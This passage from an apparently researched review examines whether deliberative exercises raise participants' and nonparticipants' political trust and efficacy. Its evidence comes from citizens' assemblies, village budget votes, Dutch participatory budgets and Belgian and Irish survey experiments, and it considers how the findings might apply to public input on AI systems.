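One positive result among six would therefore not be very surprising. In Lisbon several outcomes improved together, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence is weakest for trust. External efficacy rose in all three versions, so it is safer to conclude that members came to think the system listened to people like them than that they came to trust it.

### Control over 25 million euros

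In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress who thought her government was doing too little about wealth inequality, gave a citizens' assembly €25 million to distribute. The 50 members of the Good Council for Redistribution met in Salzburg over six weekends. Each member received €1,200 per weekend, along with childcare and interpreters if needed. They heard from academics and charities, worked in groups on subjects such as housing and health, and gave the money mainly to existing civil society projects. A legally binding trust held the funds, which guaranteed that the members' decisions would be carried out. The Snohomish assembly, by comparison, had only the county's promise to respond.

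Disslbacher and colleagues found no gain in efficacy among members of this council, though a large one would be expected if power over the result is what makes people feel that they count. They combined internal and external efficacy in an index from 0 to 1. Just after the last weekend, members scored 0.052 lower than similar people who had volunteered but not been chosen. This difference was small but statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports "no measurable effect". Eight months later the two groups no longer differed.

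The members learned a great deal. Just over 40% could say roughly what share of Austria's wealth the richest 1% own, compared with about 15% of the volunteers who were not chosen. They also converged on a tax design, with 87% favouring a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million. The assembly's website had presented this option from the start, so the organisers' framing may partly explain the agreement. Still, the six weekends changed what members knew and wanted, although they did not improve members' opinion of their own place in politics.

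Disslbacher and colleagues think the lack of a link to public institutions may explain this. The members could decide what happened to Engelhorn's money, but not what Austria does about taxes, and external efficacy is the belief that the political system responds to people. The researchers admit that it is harder to explain why the members felt no more competent themselves. Another possible explanation, which the study can't test, is that the members became better informed and drew a gloomy conclusion. They had spent weeks studying a country that has one of Europe's most unequal distributions of wealth and doesn't tax inheritances or net wealth. Someone who wants such a tax could reasonably leave with a lower opinion of how far politicians listen.

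The study counts against the idea that participation always makes people feel more influential. But political trust was not among its six main outcomes, so it can't show whether the members trusted the Austrian government any more or less. It also did not report whether they trusted Engelhorn, the sponsor, who had kept her word.

### Separating volunteers from the effect of taking part

The Austrian study has the clearest design for dealing with self-selection. The organisers wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen residents, and 1,424 registered their interest. An algorithm then drew 50 members so that the council matched the population on age, education, income and other characteristics, while keeping everyone's chances as equal as possible. Of the volunteers who were not chosen, 305 agreed to answer the researchers' surveys, and the researchers surveyed 1,002 people from the general population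 as well.

Call the average score of the members *M*, that of the unchosen volunteers *V* and that of the general population *P*. Then

*M − P* = (*M − V*) + (*V − P*).

The first term on the right, *M − V*, is the effect of taking part, because both groups had volunteered. The second, *V − P*, is the effect of self-selection, because neither group had sat on the council. A study that compares members only with the general public measures the sum of the two effects and can't separate them.

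The result for political participation depends on the comparison group. The researchers asked about activities such as signing petitions and going to demonstrations, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Members scored 0.026 higher than the general population, a difference small enough to be chance, but 0.105 lower than the unchosen volunteers, who scored 0.107 higher than the population. (The figures don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate calculation that adjusts for people's characteristics.) The council seems to have attracted unusually active people and then made them less active.

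Taking part probably did not make the members less active. A survey shortly before the first meeting found that they were already less active than the unchosen volunteers. When the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed, the apparent effect on activity disappeared, but the drop in efficacy remained. The selection algorithm may have contributed to the initial gap in activity. Graduates were far more likely to volunteer, so the algorithm had to pass over most of them to match the population. As a result, 18% of the members had a degree, compared with 47% of the unchosen volunteers.

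### Politicians at the table

In Germany, the participants met politicians and gained trust. Testing whether the politicians made the difference requires running the same event with and without them, as Värttö and colleagues did in the Finnish city of Turku in May 2020. The subject was transport in the city centre, including how far to restrict private cars, and the city council was working on a new plan for the area. The researchers randomly assigned 171 residents to 21 small online groups. Ten groups consisted only of residents, and the other eleven also included city councillors, usually two from different parties.

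Trust in political institutions hardly changed. The researchers averaged each person's trust in parties, parliament, the government and politicians on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean rose from 6.36 before to 6.43 after, a change well within what chance would produce. It rose by 0.06 points in groups with councillors and by 0.09 in groups without them. Trust in the city council and its officials rose by 0.18 points, which was also not statistically significant. That rise was almost the same in both kinds of group.

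External efficacy, by contrast, rose by 0.12 on a four-point scale in the groups with councillors and by only 0.01 in the groups without. Värttö and colleagues conclude that the councillors made no difference, because final scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. However, the groups with councillors had started slightly lower, so comparing only the final scores understates their gain. A rough calculation from the published significance levels suggests that the 0.11 difference between the two changes would be statistically significant by the usual standard, although the calculation ignores that people in the same group influence each other. Similarly, satisfaction with how fairly the city makes decisions rose by 0.21 in the groups with councillors and did not change in the others.

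The councillors may therefore have persuaded people that the system is slightly more responsive than they had thought, but this effect did not extend to trust. The Turku study had no comparison group of people who did not take part, so it is better evidence about the effect of the councillors than about the effect of the event as a whole. Outside events, such as the pandemic that had just begun, could have changed people's views of government in either direction.

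### Why the results differ

| Exercise | Who organised it | Comparison | Efficacy | Political trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German constituency days | Non-profit group with members of parliament | Other residents of the same districts | Rose | Rose |
| Lisbon's assembly | City government | Other people, and participants' earlier answers | External rose, internal did not | Rose, in exploratory research |
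| Austria's Good Council | Private donor | Volunteers who were not chosen, and the public | Fell slightly, then no difference | Not a main outcome |
| Turku's panel | Researchers with the city | Earlier answers, and groups with and without councillors | External rose slightly | No significant change |

Contact with politicians fits the efficacy results fairly well. Efficacy rose in Germany and in the Turku groups that included councillors, but not in Austria, where politicians took no part. Contact explains the trust results less well, since including councillors in Turku made no difference to trust. Members of a national parliament may impress people more than local councillors do, and a day together in person may have more effect than an online meeting. The participants also differed. Germany's organisers sought out people who had given up on politics, whose views had plenty of room to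 improve, while participants in Turku already trusted their institutions fairly well.

The evidence on links to public institutions is similar. External efficacy rose among participants in Lisbon's assembly, which belongs to the city government, but not among those in Austria's, which had no such link. The link may not explain the difference, because Austria's assembly was also much longer and covered the whole country. A link was not enough to raise trust in Turku, where participants knew that their discussions would feed into the council's decision but trusted political institutions about as much afterward as before.

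Small samples may explain the null result in the early draft of the Lisbon study, but they don't explain the results from Turku or Austria. In Turku, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.2 on the ten-point scale. The study could have missed a tiny gain in trust, but not one that a politician would notice. In Austria, the interval for efficacy just after the council runs from about −0.10 to just below zero, which leaves almost no room for a rise.

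Dropouts are a more serious problem in Austria, where 39 of the 50 members completed the survey after the last meeting and only 28 completed the one eight months later. Members who resented the council were presumably the least willing to answer, so the remaining answers would make the council look better than it was, and the finding of no gain would still hold. But members may also have dropped out because they were busy or had lost interest, and a survey of 28 people could miss a moderate effect in either direction. In Turku, 165 of the 171 participants answered the trust questions both times, so dropouts can't explain the result there.

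The choice of survey question probably explains more than either of these. Hallo Bundestag says that its events build trust in politicians, parties and national politics. In a separate evaluation described in *Participation strengthens trust in governments*, trust in politicians in particular was stronger after the events than before. People who have just spent a day with an attentive politician have learned more about politicians than about whether parliament as a whole is trustworthy. The Turku researchers averaged trust in politicians with trust in parties, parliament and the government, so a gain on one item would have been diluted.

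Research on deliberative polls also tends to emphasise outcomes other than trust. Disslbacher and colleagues cite two papers by Fishkin and his co-authors on America in One Room, the 2019 poll of US voters. They cite the 2021 paper as evidence that deliberation reduces polarisation, and the 2024 paper as evidence that it can raise efficacy and participation. America in One Room had a control group, which most such exercises lack. But Republicans and Democrats can move closer together on immigration and still distrust the government that handles it. Opinions also converged in Austria, but efficacy did not increase.

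The better studies suggest that meeting officials, or advising a public body that has asked for advice, can make participants feel that the system is somewhat more responsive. There is evidence from Germany that such participation makes people trust political institutions more, but the evidence from Lisbon is tentative and there is none from Turku. The main outcomes in these studies concern politics, so even the German result is not direct evidence about trust in a technology.

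### Who accepts the invitation

All these effects were found among people who agreed to take part. In Turku, 171 of the 12,000 people who received a letter took part (about 1.4%), and they were better educated than the city as a whole. In Lisbon, where the city does not adjust the lottery to match the population, *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that participants, like elected politicians, more often had white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

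Organisers can use quotas to correct for education and age, but attitudes are harder to correct for. Austria's Good Council matched the population closely on nine characteristics, including whether people thought the distribution of wealth was fair, but the people who volunteered were more politically active than the average Austrian and keener on taxing wealth and inheritances. In another Austrian experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024, *Representative Personalities?*) found that people who joined an assembly after a standard invitation differed from the population in locus of control, which is how far they believe their own actions determine what happens to them. That trait is close to efficacy. A quota for age or income would not remove the difference, and researchers who compared members with the public after an assembly might mistake it for an effect of the assembly.

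Poland's first national citizens' assembly is relevant to sponsors who hope to win back disaffected people. A civil society organisation ran it in 2022, on how to reduce energy poverty. Nearly 100 people met over five days and made more than 100 non-binding recommendations. Paulis and Pospieszna (2024), in *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy?*, surveyed 68 of them before and after the assembly. The researchers expected it to have the greatest effect on members who were dissatisfied with Polish democracy, since those members had the most to gain.

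Paulis and Pospieszna found no statistically significant differences between dissatisfied and satisfied members. On a five-point scale, confidence in one's own political competence rose by 1.0 among the dissatisfied members and by 0.9 among the rest. Support for mini-publics and faith in other citizens' ability to decide political questions also rose in the group as a whole. With only 25 people in the dissatisfied group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also divided the members at the median, so even members who rated Polish democracy 3 on a ten-point scale counted as satisfied.

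Before the Polish assembly began, its dissatisfied members were more interested in politics than the satisfied ones and felt more competent at it. Among all respondents, 68% were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 42% of the Polish population. Dissatisfied people who follow politics closely may welcome five days of discussion, but those who have stopped following the news probably ignored the invitation. The assembly therefore provides little evidence about whether taking part would restore this second group's trust in government.

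The Polish study also lacked a comparison group, as before-and-after surveys usually do. About a third of the members did not complete both surveys, and Paulis and Pospieszna acknowledge that these members may have been more sceptical of the assembly. The gains they report are in members' opinions of themselves, their fellow citizens and assemblies. They do not report a change in political trust, and greater confidence in ordinary people does not necessarily bring greater confidence in the government.

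### The figure from Westminster

The change was far larger in London, where the share of members of Westminster's 2023 climate assembly who trusted the council to act on their recommendations rose from 52% to 73%. Involve uses this increase to argue that participation restores trust in democratic institutions, but gives no figure for a comparison group.

According to Participedia, the assembly had 47 members, who met over two weekends. If all of them answered both times, the rise amounts to about ten people. Chance would not easily produce a net gain that large, because more than half the members would have had to change their answers in one direction or the other. A percentage of this kind can exaggerate how much people changed their minds, because a member who moves from slightly doubtful to slightly confident counts the same as one who moves from hostile to convinced. Turku's average score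 on a ten-point scale doesn't have this problem, which is one reason the two results look so different.

The bigger difference is that the Westminster members were asked what they expected the council to do with the proposals they had just written, not how much they trusted the council or government in general. They had good reason to revise that expectation over two weekends, since the council had paid for the assembly and they had seen how it was run. A member could think the council sincere about cycle lanes and still distrust it over housing or parking fines. Similarly, participants in Turku became a little more satisfied with how fairly and responsively the city makes decisions, but their trust in the city's institutions did not rise significantly.

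Events can prove a prediction about the council's conduct right or wrong, which is an advantage over a rating of general trust. The 73% who said in 2023 that Westminster would act on their proposals can check whether it has. If it hasn't, they trusted it too much, and a survey on the last day of an assembly is too early to show how they feel about that.

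## Studies of participatory budgeting and local votes

Members of Westminster's climate assembly may have to wait years to see whether the council acts on their proposals. The result of a local budget vote is easier to check, because residents can see whether the city builds the playground they voted for. Voting also takes only a few minutes, so many more people can take part. Researchers can then survey something close to the whole affected public, instead of the few dozen people who spent their weekends at an assembly.

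Good comparisons are rare because most research on participatory budgeting consists of interviews. Cities also choose whether to adopt it, so those that do may already differ from their neighbours. The strongest evidence on local votes comes from villages in Indonesia and Afghanistan, where researchers randomly assigned how each village would choose its public works. The villagers made the same sort of choice about public money as in participatory budgeting, although neither programme followed the Porto Alegre model.

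### A vote or a meeting in Indonesia

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages applying for money from a national development programme. Each village could propose two projects, one general and one from the village's women. These were typically roads, water supplies or irrigation channels. Ordinarily a meeting of representatives chose each proposal. The villages had an average of 2,200 residents, but about 48 people attended the average meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or delegates of village groups. In 17 randomly chosen villages, residents voted instead. All adults could vote on the general project, and women also voted on the women's project. Turnout averaged 79%.

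The vote hardly changed the kind of general project villages asked for. Roads and bridges made up 59% of these projects in the voting villages and 61% in the others. Some locations changed, and the women's projects moved towards poorer parts of the village. Villagers' satisfaction changed much more. The share who said the choice was at least somewhat in line with their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the voting villages.

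The table shows the vote's average effect on answers scored from 0 (least favourable) to 1 (most favourable). The last column adjusts for the project's type and location, and for whether the person had wanted that project.

| Question | Effect of the vote | After allowing for the project chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Was the choice in line with your wishes? | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Will the project benefit you personally? | 0.126 | 0.085 |
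| Was the choice fair? | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | 0.103 | 0.087 |
| Do you approve of the village head's work? | −0.023 (not significant) | – |
| Do you approve of the president's work? | 0.032 (not significant) | – |

Most of the gain in satisfaction remains in the last column, so it seems to come mainly from the vote itself. The result of the vote also mattered. People scored 0.096 higher on the first question when the project was to be in their own hamlet, compared with 0.059 higher when they had had a vote. The outcome also had more effect than the procedure among the Swedish schoolchildren and survey respondents. The Indonesian comparison is less rigorous, because Olken randomised the vote but not the location of the project.

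Olken also points out that satisfaction rose among the people who had gained a vote. Men and women both became more satisfied with the general project. On the women's project, where men had no vote, the score for whether the project matched respondents' wishes rose by 0.071 among women but only 0.010 among men. This hints that other people's participation does little for those who are left out, but neither figure is precise and the difference between them could be due to chance.

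Another possible explanation is that, if vote-trading was common, people may have been pleased with what they were promised rather than with the vote itself. Villagers who had a vote were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them, and one village head persuaded a hamlet to back its neighbour's project by promising to seek a road for it later. But only two respondents reported being offered anything for their support.

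The experiment found no improvement in villagers' opinion of the authorities. However, the estimate for the village head is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.08, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Olken takes the lack of change as a sign that villagers' other answers were about the programme and did not reflect a general warming towards government. The result is discouraging for a sponsor hoping to gain trust from a popular vote.

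The villagers also gave these answers before anyone had built anything. The programme had not yet decided which proposals to fund, and it later funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. Completed projects therefore can't explain the rise in satisfaction. We also don't know how people felt in the villages that voted for a road and never got one.

### The Afghan experiment

*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports a similar experiment in 250 Afghan villages. A national programme gave each village a grant, on average about $31,000, and an elected village council listed possible projects. Half the villages, chosen at random, then held a secret ballot. In the rest, the council called a public meeting and made the final choice itself. Where monitors were present, about 61% of adults voted and about a third attended the meetings.

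The researchers surveyed villagers about a year after work on the projects began. They asked four yes-or-no questions: whether the person disagreed with a recent decision by the village's leaders, credited the leaders with economic improvements, was satisfied with the leaders' work, and thought their own household was better off than a year earlier. They reversed the first answer so that higher always meant more satisfied, converted each answer to its distance from that question's average in standard deviations, and averaged the four results.

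Satisfaction was 0.084 higher in the villages that voted. That is a small effect. For a question on which villagers are evenly divided, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the effect amounts to

0.084 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04,

or about four more people in every hundred giving the favourable answer. It was 0.067 among men and 0.111 among women, and allowing for the projects chosen reduced the overall figure only to 0.073.

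These questions come closer to measuring trust in a sponsor than most of Olken's do, since three of the four are about the village's leaders. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because an improvement of four percentage points would have been too small to detect in 49 Indonesian villages.

In Afghanistan, unlike in Indonesia, the vote also changed which projects won. Male village leaders' preferences influenced the choice at meetings but not in ballots. Where the same headman had been in office throughout, projects chosen by ballot were also roughly two-thirds farther from his house than those chosen at meetings, although that estimate is imprecise. Villagers were less satisfied when the leaders had wanted the winning project, and more satisfied when ordinary men had wanted it. This last finding is a correlation, because nobody randomised which projects won.

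So the villagers had some reason to think better of how their village was run, but less reason to think better of the economy. The published version of *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017) reports no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot had more impact than those chosen at meetings. The villagers seem to have credited the vote with benefits that the researchers could not find.

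A larger trial by the same team tested the programme as a whole, including its elections, grants and projects. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2015), in *The National Solidarity Programme*, compared the 250 villages with another 250 that had not yet joined. The programme increased electricity use by 26% and gave more people clean water. After two years villagers also thought better of central and regional government. This improvement was gone by the final survey, four years after the start, when nearly all the projects were complete. The researchers conclude that people's view of government depends on whether it keeps delivering services. Opinions of local governance worsened, which they attribute partly to the creation of new councils alongside the traditional leaders. The programme disputes the findings on local governance.

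That trial can't separate the effects of having a say from those of receiving a grant, but it shows how quickly goodwill towards government can fade. The 0.084 advantage of voting comes from a 2009 survey, taken before the programme's effect on opinions of government wore off, so the advantage may have faded too.

### Participants in four Dutch budgets

In Europe, the best panel data come from participatory budgets in Duiven, Maastricht and two parts of Amsterdam. Residents picked themes, discussed how to divide the money between them, and then voted on individual projects. Researchers surveyed participants just before the first round and just after the second. They measured populist attitudes, meaning the view that politics is a struggle between good ordinary people and a corrupt, unresponsive elite. People with strong populist attitudes tend to have little political trust, but the two are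 not the same.

Populist attitudes, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by an average of 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Among participants who had started at 3.5 or higher, roughly the most populist quarter, the average fell by 0.34, while among the others it rose by 0.09. The fall of 0.34 and the difference of 0.43 between the two groups' changes were significant, but the rise was not. The researchers conclude that participatory budgeting can win over the people most disillusioned with politics.

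This is the result that sponsors would most like to be true, and it is weaker than it looks. Regression to the mean, which may also have affected the German results, would produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score is 3.0, that the most populist group averages 3.8, and that people's answers on the two occasions correlate at 0.7. Even if the event had no effect at all, we would expect the group's average to fall by

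(1 − 0.7) × (3.8 − 3.0) = 0.24,

while the average among everyone else rose slightly. The researchers tried to rule this out by using each person's exact starting score instead of two groups, and people with higher scores still fell further. But regression to the mean predicts that too. The study had no comparison group of equally populist people who stayed at home. The difference between the groups also lost its statistical significance when the researchers drew the line somewhere other than 3.5.

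The finding of no overall change is more reliable, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. It applies only to participants, who were older, better educated and more interested in politics than the average Dutch person. Turkenburg has surveyed the wider Dutch public.

The second survey also came before the final vote and before the city had paid for anything, so participants did not yet know whether officials would keep their word. Other research suggests this matters. Coleman and Sampaio (2017) found in interviews that taking part in an online participatory budget increased people's external efficacy (their belief that government responds to citizens) only if the city carried out the result. In New York, Swaner (2017) found that participants gained respect for their council members but lost trust in unelected officials who communicated badly with them.

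### Taxes in Brazil

Paying tax is a harder test of people's attitude to government than answering a survey. Touchton, Wampler and Peixoto (2021), in *Of Democratic Governance and Revenue*, found that Brazilian municipalities with participatory institutions raise more tax than comparable municipalities without them. In a summary of an earlier version, DemocracySpot's *New Research on Participatory Governance and Tax Compliance* (2019), Peixoto reported that across all 5,570 municipalities, those that adopted participatory budgeting collected up to 39% more in local taxes.

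This is a correlation. Municipalities adopted participatory budgeting voluntarily, and those that did may have been better run or better off to begin with. Having money could also lead cities to adopt participatory budgeting, because a city with nothing to invest has little for residents to vote on. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* starts from the hypothesis that the practice lost its political appeal as less of the budget remained free to spend. If so, the cities that kept it would be those with healthy revenues.

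Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean that people are more willing to pay taxes, because a city can collect more by updating its property register or pursuing people who owe it money. The working paper had "tax compliance" in its title. The journal article changed this to "tax generation", which more accurately describes what the researchers measured.

Even if participatory budgeting did make people more willing to pay, having a say may not have been the reason. Gonçalves (2013) found that municipalities using it between 1990 and 2004 spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that infant mortality fell. People may be more willing to pay because the city has connected their street to the sewers. Better services would still be a benefit of participation, and arguably a sounder basis for trust than enjoying being asked, but the city has to deliver them.

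An online experiment described by DemocracySpot gives some support to the idea that asking people for their views matters. The study covered 65,000 people in 50 countries and found that they felt more committed to paying tax when they could tell the government how they wanted it to spend the money. The design allows a causal conclusion about the commitment people reported, but doesn't show whether they paid more.

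### Judging the process of a petition

In a survey of 1,470 users of a Swedish e-petition system, people's general attitudes and their judgement of the process both helped to predict whether their trust had fallen, stayed the same or risen. Finnish researchers surveyed 421 users of a website for citizens' initiatives before and after parliament decided on the first such initiative. Satisfaction with the outcome and with the process both predicted changes in political trust, but satisfaction with the process was the stronger predictor.

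The Finnish result seems to contradict the Swedish experiments, in which the outcome mattered more. But the experiments varied the procedure itself, while the petition studies recorded people's opinions of the procedure, which depend partly on whether they won and how much they already trusted parliament. The petition studies are therefore weak evidence that a better process would raise trust, though they show that users can lose trust.

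Karlsson, Åström and Adenskog studied an online exercise in Estonia in which state institutions collected proposals from the public. Overall, participants became more distrustful of political institutions, though their trust in other people rose. Participants who were satisfied with the exercise and well disposed beforehand were more likely to gain trust in political institutions, so a survey of only the satisfied participants would have made the exercise look like a success.

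### How far the findings carry over to technology

The Indonesian villagers were more satisfied with a proposal they had voted on, even though nothing had been built. People who voted on a rule for an AI system could well be more satisfied with it too. But most of the villagers' satisfaction was with the decision and the process. In the Afghan experiment, voting slightly improved people's opinion of their leaders. None of the studies of local votes and petitions measured trust in a technology, and trust would be an odd thing to measure for a project such as a road.

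Villagers also knew what they were choosing, since they had used roads and carried water all their lives. Beath and colleagues argue that the leaders therefore had little relevant knowledge that ordinary people lacked. They add that a direct vote can lead to worse decisions where leaders do know more. An AI system's developer knows far more about it than the public does, though even the developer often can't predict its effects. Briefings can narrow the gap, which is one reason to prefer an assembly to a simple vote, but far fewer people take part in an assembly.

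The village votes were also easy because the money came from outside, and villagers only had to choose which useful thing to buy with it. A hamlet that lost the vote had to do without a new road, but nobody forced an unwanted one on it. Many people object to a technology because they don't want it at all, or because someone else will profit while they bear the risk. Letting them vote only on which version they prefer doesn't address either objection.

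The comparison is weaker still because chatbot users are far removed from the company. An Afghan villager could walk to the new well and complain to the council if it was dry. Chatbot users live in many countries, cannot vote out the company's directors, and have no easy way to check whether it has followed their advice. The company can also retrain its model a month after a vote, whereas a well stays where people voted to put it. Finally, Olken found that voting affected perceived fairness in the poorer villages of his sample, but the effect was close to zero in the better-off ones, so the result may not apply to richer countries.

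The findings should apply best to a local, limited use of technology whose sponsor has promised to abide by the result. Snohomish County could, for instance, let residents vote on whether to spend part of its budget on translation software. They could see whether the county had bought the software, though most could not tell how often it mistranslated.

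## Survey experiments on people who did not take part

Unlike a village vote open to every adult, a mini-public leaves out almost everyone. Survey experiments test how nonparticipants judge a decision when they read that a mini-public was involved.

Van Dijk and Lefevere give three reasons why people might view a decision more favourably when strangers helped to shape it. The members of a mini-public are ordinary people, so nonparticipants may see them as "people like me". They also spend days studying a subject that most people have no time for, which may make their judgement worth relying on. And a government that goes to this trouble and expense appears to care what the public thinks.

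A sponsor would have to do different things depending on which reason applies. If nonparticipants trust a mini-public because its members resemble them, a skewed membership should weaken the effect. If they trust it because the government seems to be listening, the effect should depend on what the government does with the advice.

A study in Northern Ireland offers some evidence that people are more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision when its members resemble them. In 2019 researchers brought 49 residents together for a day to discuss whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom, and later described the event to 1,018 people who had not been there. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much they were like the respondents, the members scored 6.1 on average and Northern Ireland's politicians 2.5. Each extra point of likeness was associated with about 0.6 points more willingness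 to accept the outcome, even after controlling for whether the respondent wanted to stay in the UK. But this is a correlation, and people who already like the idea of an assembly may be more likely to say that its members resemble them. The region had also been without a government of its own for more than two years, which probably lowered the politicians' score.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that nonparticipants have no good reason for this kind of trust. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) summarise her argument in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*. People outside a mini-public can't know whether its members share their interests, values and policy goals. They didn't choose the members and can't vote them out. Members also often change their minds during discussion, so a group that began with the same spread of opinion as the public may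 finish with views that the public, which has not heard the evidence, would reject. If the group's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to people who may disagree with them. Lafont would therefore let mini-publics advise and stimulate public debate, but not make decisions.

In her argument, two of the reasons for trust conflict, because the more the members learn, the less they resemble everyone else. A defender of mini-publics can fairly reply that someone who started with my values and then studied the question is exactly the person whose advice I should want. But to rely on that reply, I need to know roughly where the members started and what changed their minds, and I am unlikely to learn that from a short news item.

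Lafont is arguing about whether people ought to defer, so no survey can refute her. A survey can show whether they are willing to.

### How much power people would give a mini-public

Researchers have tested this with conjoint experiments, in which respondents compare pairs of imaginary mini-publics. A computer randomly sets each feature, such as the number of members or whether their decision is binding. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the chance that respondents prefer a mini-public.

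In an early experiment of this kind, 167 students at the University of Stuttgart rated mini-publics that made binding decisions lowest and those that advised elected politicians highest. About half the students had first read arguments for and against the different designs, including Lafont's criticism. These students preferred weaker powers even more clearly, as Lafont would expect. But they also rated mini-publics higher overall, including on features they had read no arguments about, so the reading may have made the idea more appealing in general.

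Politics students are an unusual sample for a question about the general public. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, ran a similar experiment with 2,039 people in Germany, who first watched a short video explaining mini-publics. These participants also preferred mini-publics to give advice rather than make binding decisions. They wanted the government to start the process, politicians to sit alongside the citizens, a lottery to choose members, and the group to be large and reach a clear majority. By these criteria, Snohomish County's assembly on AI would do well on its lottery and 80% threshold but badly on its size, with only 29 members.

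Respondents were also about 6.5 percentage points more likely to support a mini-public when it recommended what they already wanted. Only the mini-public's size had a comparable effect. Support was higher when the mini-public discussed foreign aid or cutting emissions, and lowest when it discussed cryptocurrency. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that respondents may doubt whether ordinary people can handle such a technical subject. If so, they could have the same doubt about AI, but the four subjects differed in too many ways to tell whether this explanation is right.

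Advocates often recommend mini-publics to win back people who have given up on politics. In Germany, these people were less opposed to binding decisions than others were, but most were indifferent and few were keen. On a seven-point scale, respondents with populist attitudes rated mini-publics higher on average than other respondents did (4.38 compared with 4.12), but people with low external efficacy rated them lower than people with high efficacy did (4.12 compared with 4.37).

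Goldberg and colleagues then ran identical experiments on about 2,000 people in each of three countries, the United States, Ireland and Finland. They chose countries that differ in political trust, which is high in Finland and low in the United States, and in experience with mini-publics, which is greatest in Ireland. The results were almost the same in all three. People thought well of mini-publics but were reluctant to give them binding power or independence from existing institutions, and most wanted them to supplement elected bodies, not replace them.

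People who had taken part in a mini-public were more open to giving such bodies power, but fewer than 5% of respondents had done so, and they may have been unusually keen on the idea beforehand. About 40% of the Irish respondents and half of the Americans had never heard of mini-publics. Only about half of the American and Finnish respondents expressed high trust in fellow citizens as political decision-makers, and Már and Gastil found that US voters were often unsure about mini-publics or distrusted them.

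So most people agree with Lafont's practical conclusion, though perhaps not for her reasons. According to Goldberg and colleagues, people are reluctant to hand power to mini-publics partly because they have never seen one at work. If that is the main reason, the reluctance should weaken as mini-publics become familiar, but Lafont's objection would still apply.

### When the government ignores the advice

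A government that only asks for advice can reject it, and many governments reject at least some. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, political scientists who doubt that Americans want to be involved in politics, tested how people react to being overruled. In their experiment, one player decided how to split $20 and always kept $17. Respondents who could comment beforehand thought the player was less fair, and were less satisfied with their $3, than respondents who could not. This resembles the frustration effect that Folger found in the 1970s. But these respondents had spoken for themselves, whereas nonparticipants only read that somebody else was ignored.

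Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether the effect extends to people who did not take part. In the summer of 2020 they showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, invented newspaper articles about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, the Flemish government had asked a mini-public of 50 randomly chosen citizens for advice. The citizens heard experts, held discussions and recommended two measures, such as investment in cycle lanes or railways. The government then adopted both measures, one or neither. In the other two versions, the government decided without a mini-public, either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

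The table compares full adoption and no adoption with a decision the government made after only internal discussion. All answers are on seven-point scales.

| Question | Government adopts both measures | Government adopts neither |
|---|---|---|
| How fair was the process? | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| How willing are you to accept the decision? | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Do you trust the government to decide well about transport? | +0.20 | −0.26 |
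| Do you trust the government? | No significant change | −0.24 |

When the government ignored the mini-public, people therefore thought worse of the process, the decision and the government than if there had been no mini-public. When the government adopted one measure out of two, scores were still between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than with no mini-public, although Van Dijk and Lefevere had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

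The gains and losses for the process and the decision are about equal in size, but for trust in the government as a whole only the loss is clear, so a sponsor hoping to raise political trust risked lowering it for little likely gain. The small rise in trust on transport was no longer significant when compared with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups, so ordinary consultation may have some of the same effect. The ten-point rise in trust in government that Involve cites looks optimistic beside these results, though the questions differ.

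Trust in the government on transport was 0.46 points higher when the government followed the advice than when it rejected it. A more encouraging reading is that respondents judged the government by what it did, as they should if trust is to be well placed.

### The Irish experiment

A second experiment, in Ireland, found a smaller penalty. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. They then described an imaginary decision that always went against the respondent's own view. They focused on the losing side because winners tend to accept a decision however it is made.

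Some respondents read that parliament had made the decision, and others that voters had made it in a referendum. In each case there was either no mini-public, a mini-public whose recommendation became the final decision, or one whose recommendation parliament or the voters overturned. The final decision always went against the respondent's preference, so the mini-public had agreed with the respondent only when its recommendation was overturned.

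The averages below, on scales from 0 to 10, follow from the published regression results.

| Who decided | Role of the mini-public | Fairness of the process | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Recommendation followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament | Recommendation overturned | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Recommendation followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |
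| Referendum | Recommendation overturned | 6.9 | 7.0 |

People on the losing side of a decision in parliament rated the process 1.2 points fairer if a mini-public had also come out against them. This is a notable gain for a sponsor who has to persuade losers. When parliament overturned the mini-public's recommendation, most of the gain disappeared, and the remaining 0.3 points for fairness and 0.1 for acceptance could easily be due to chance. Even so, parliament did not score lower than when it acted alone, whereas the government in Belgium did.

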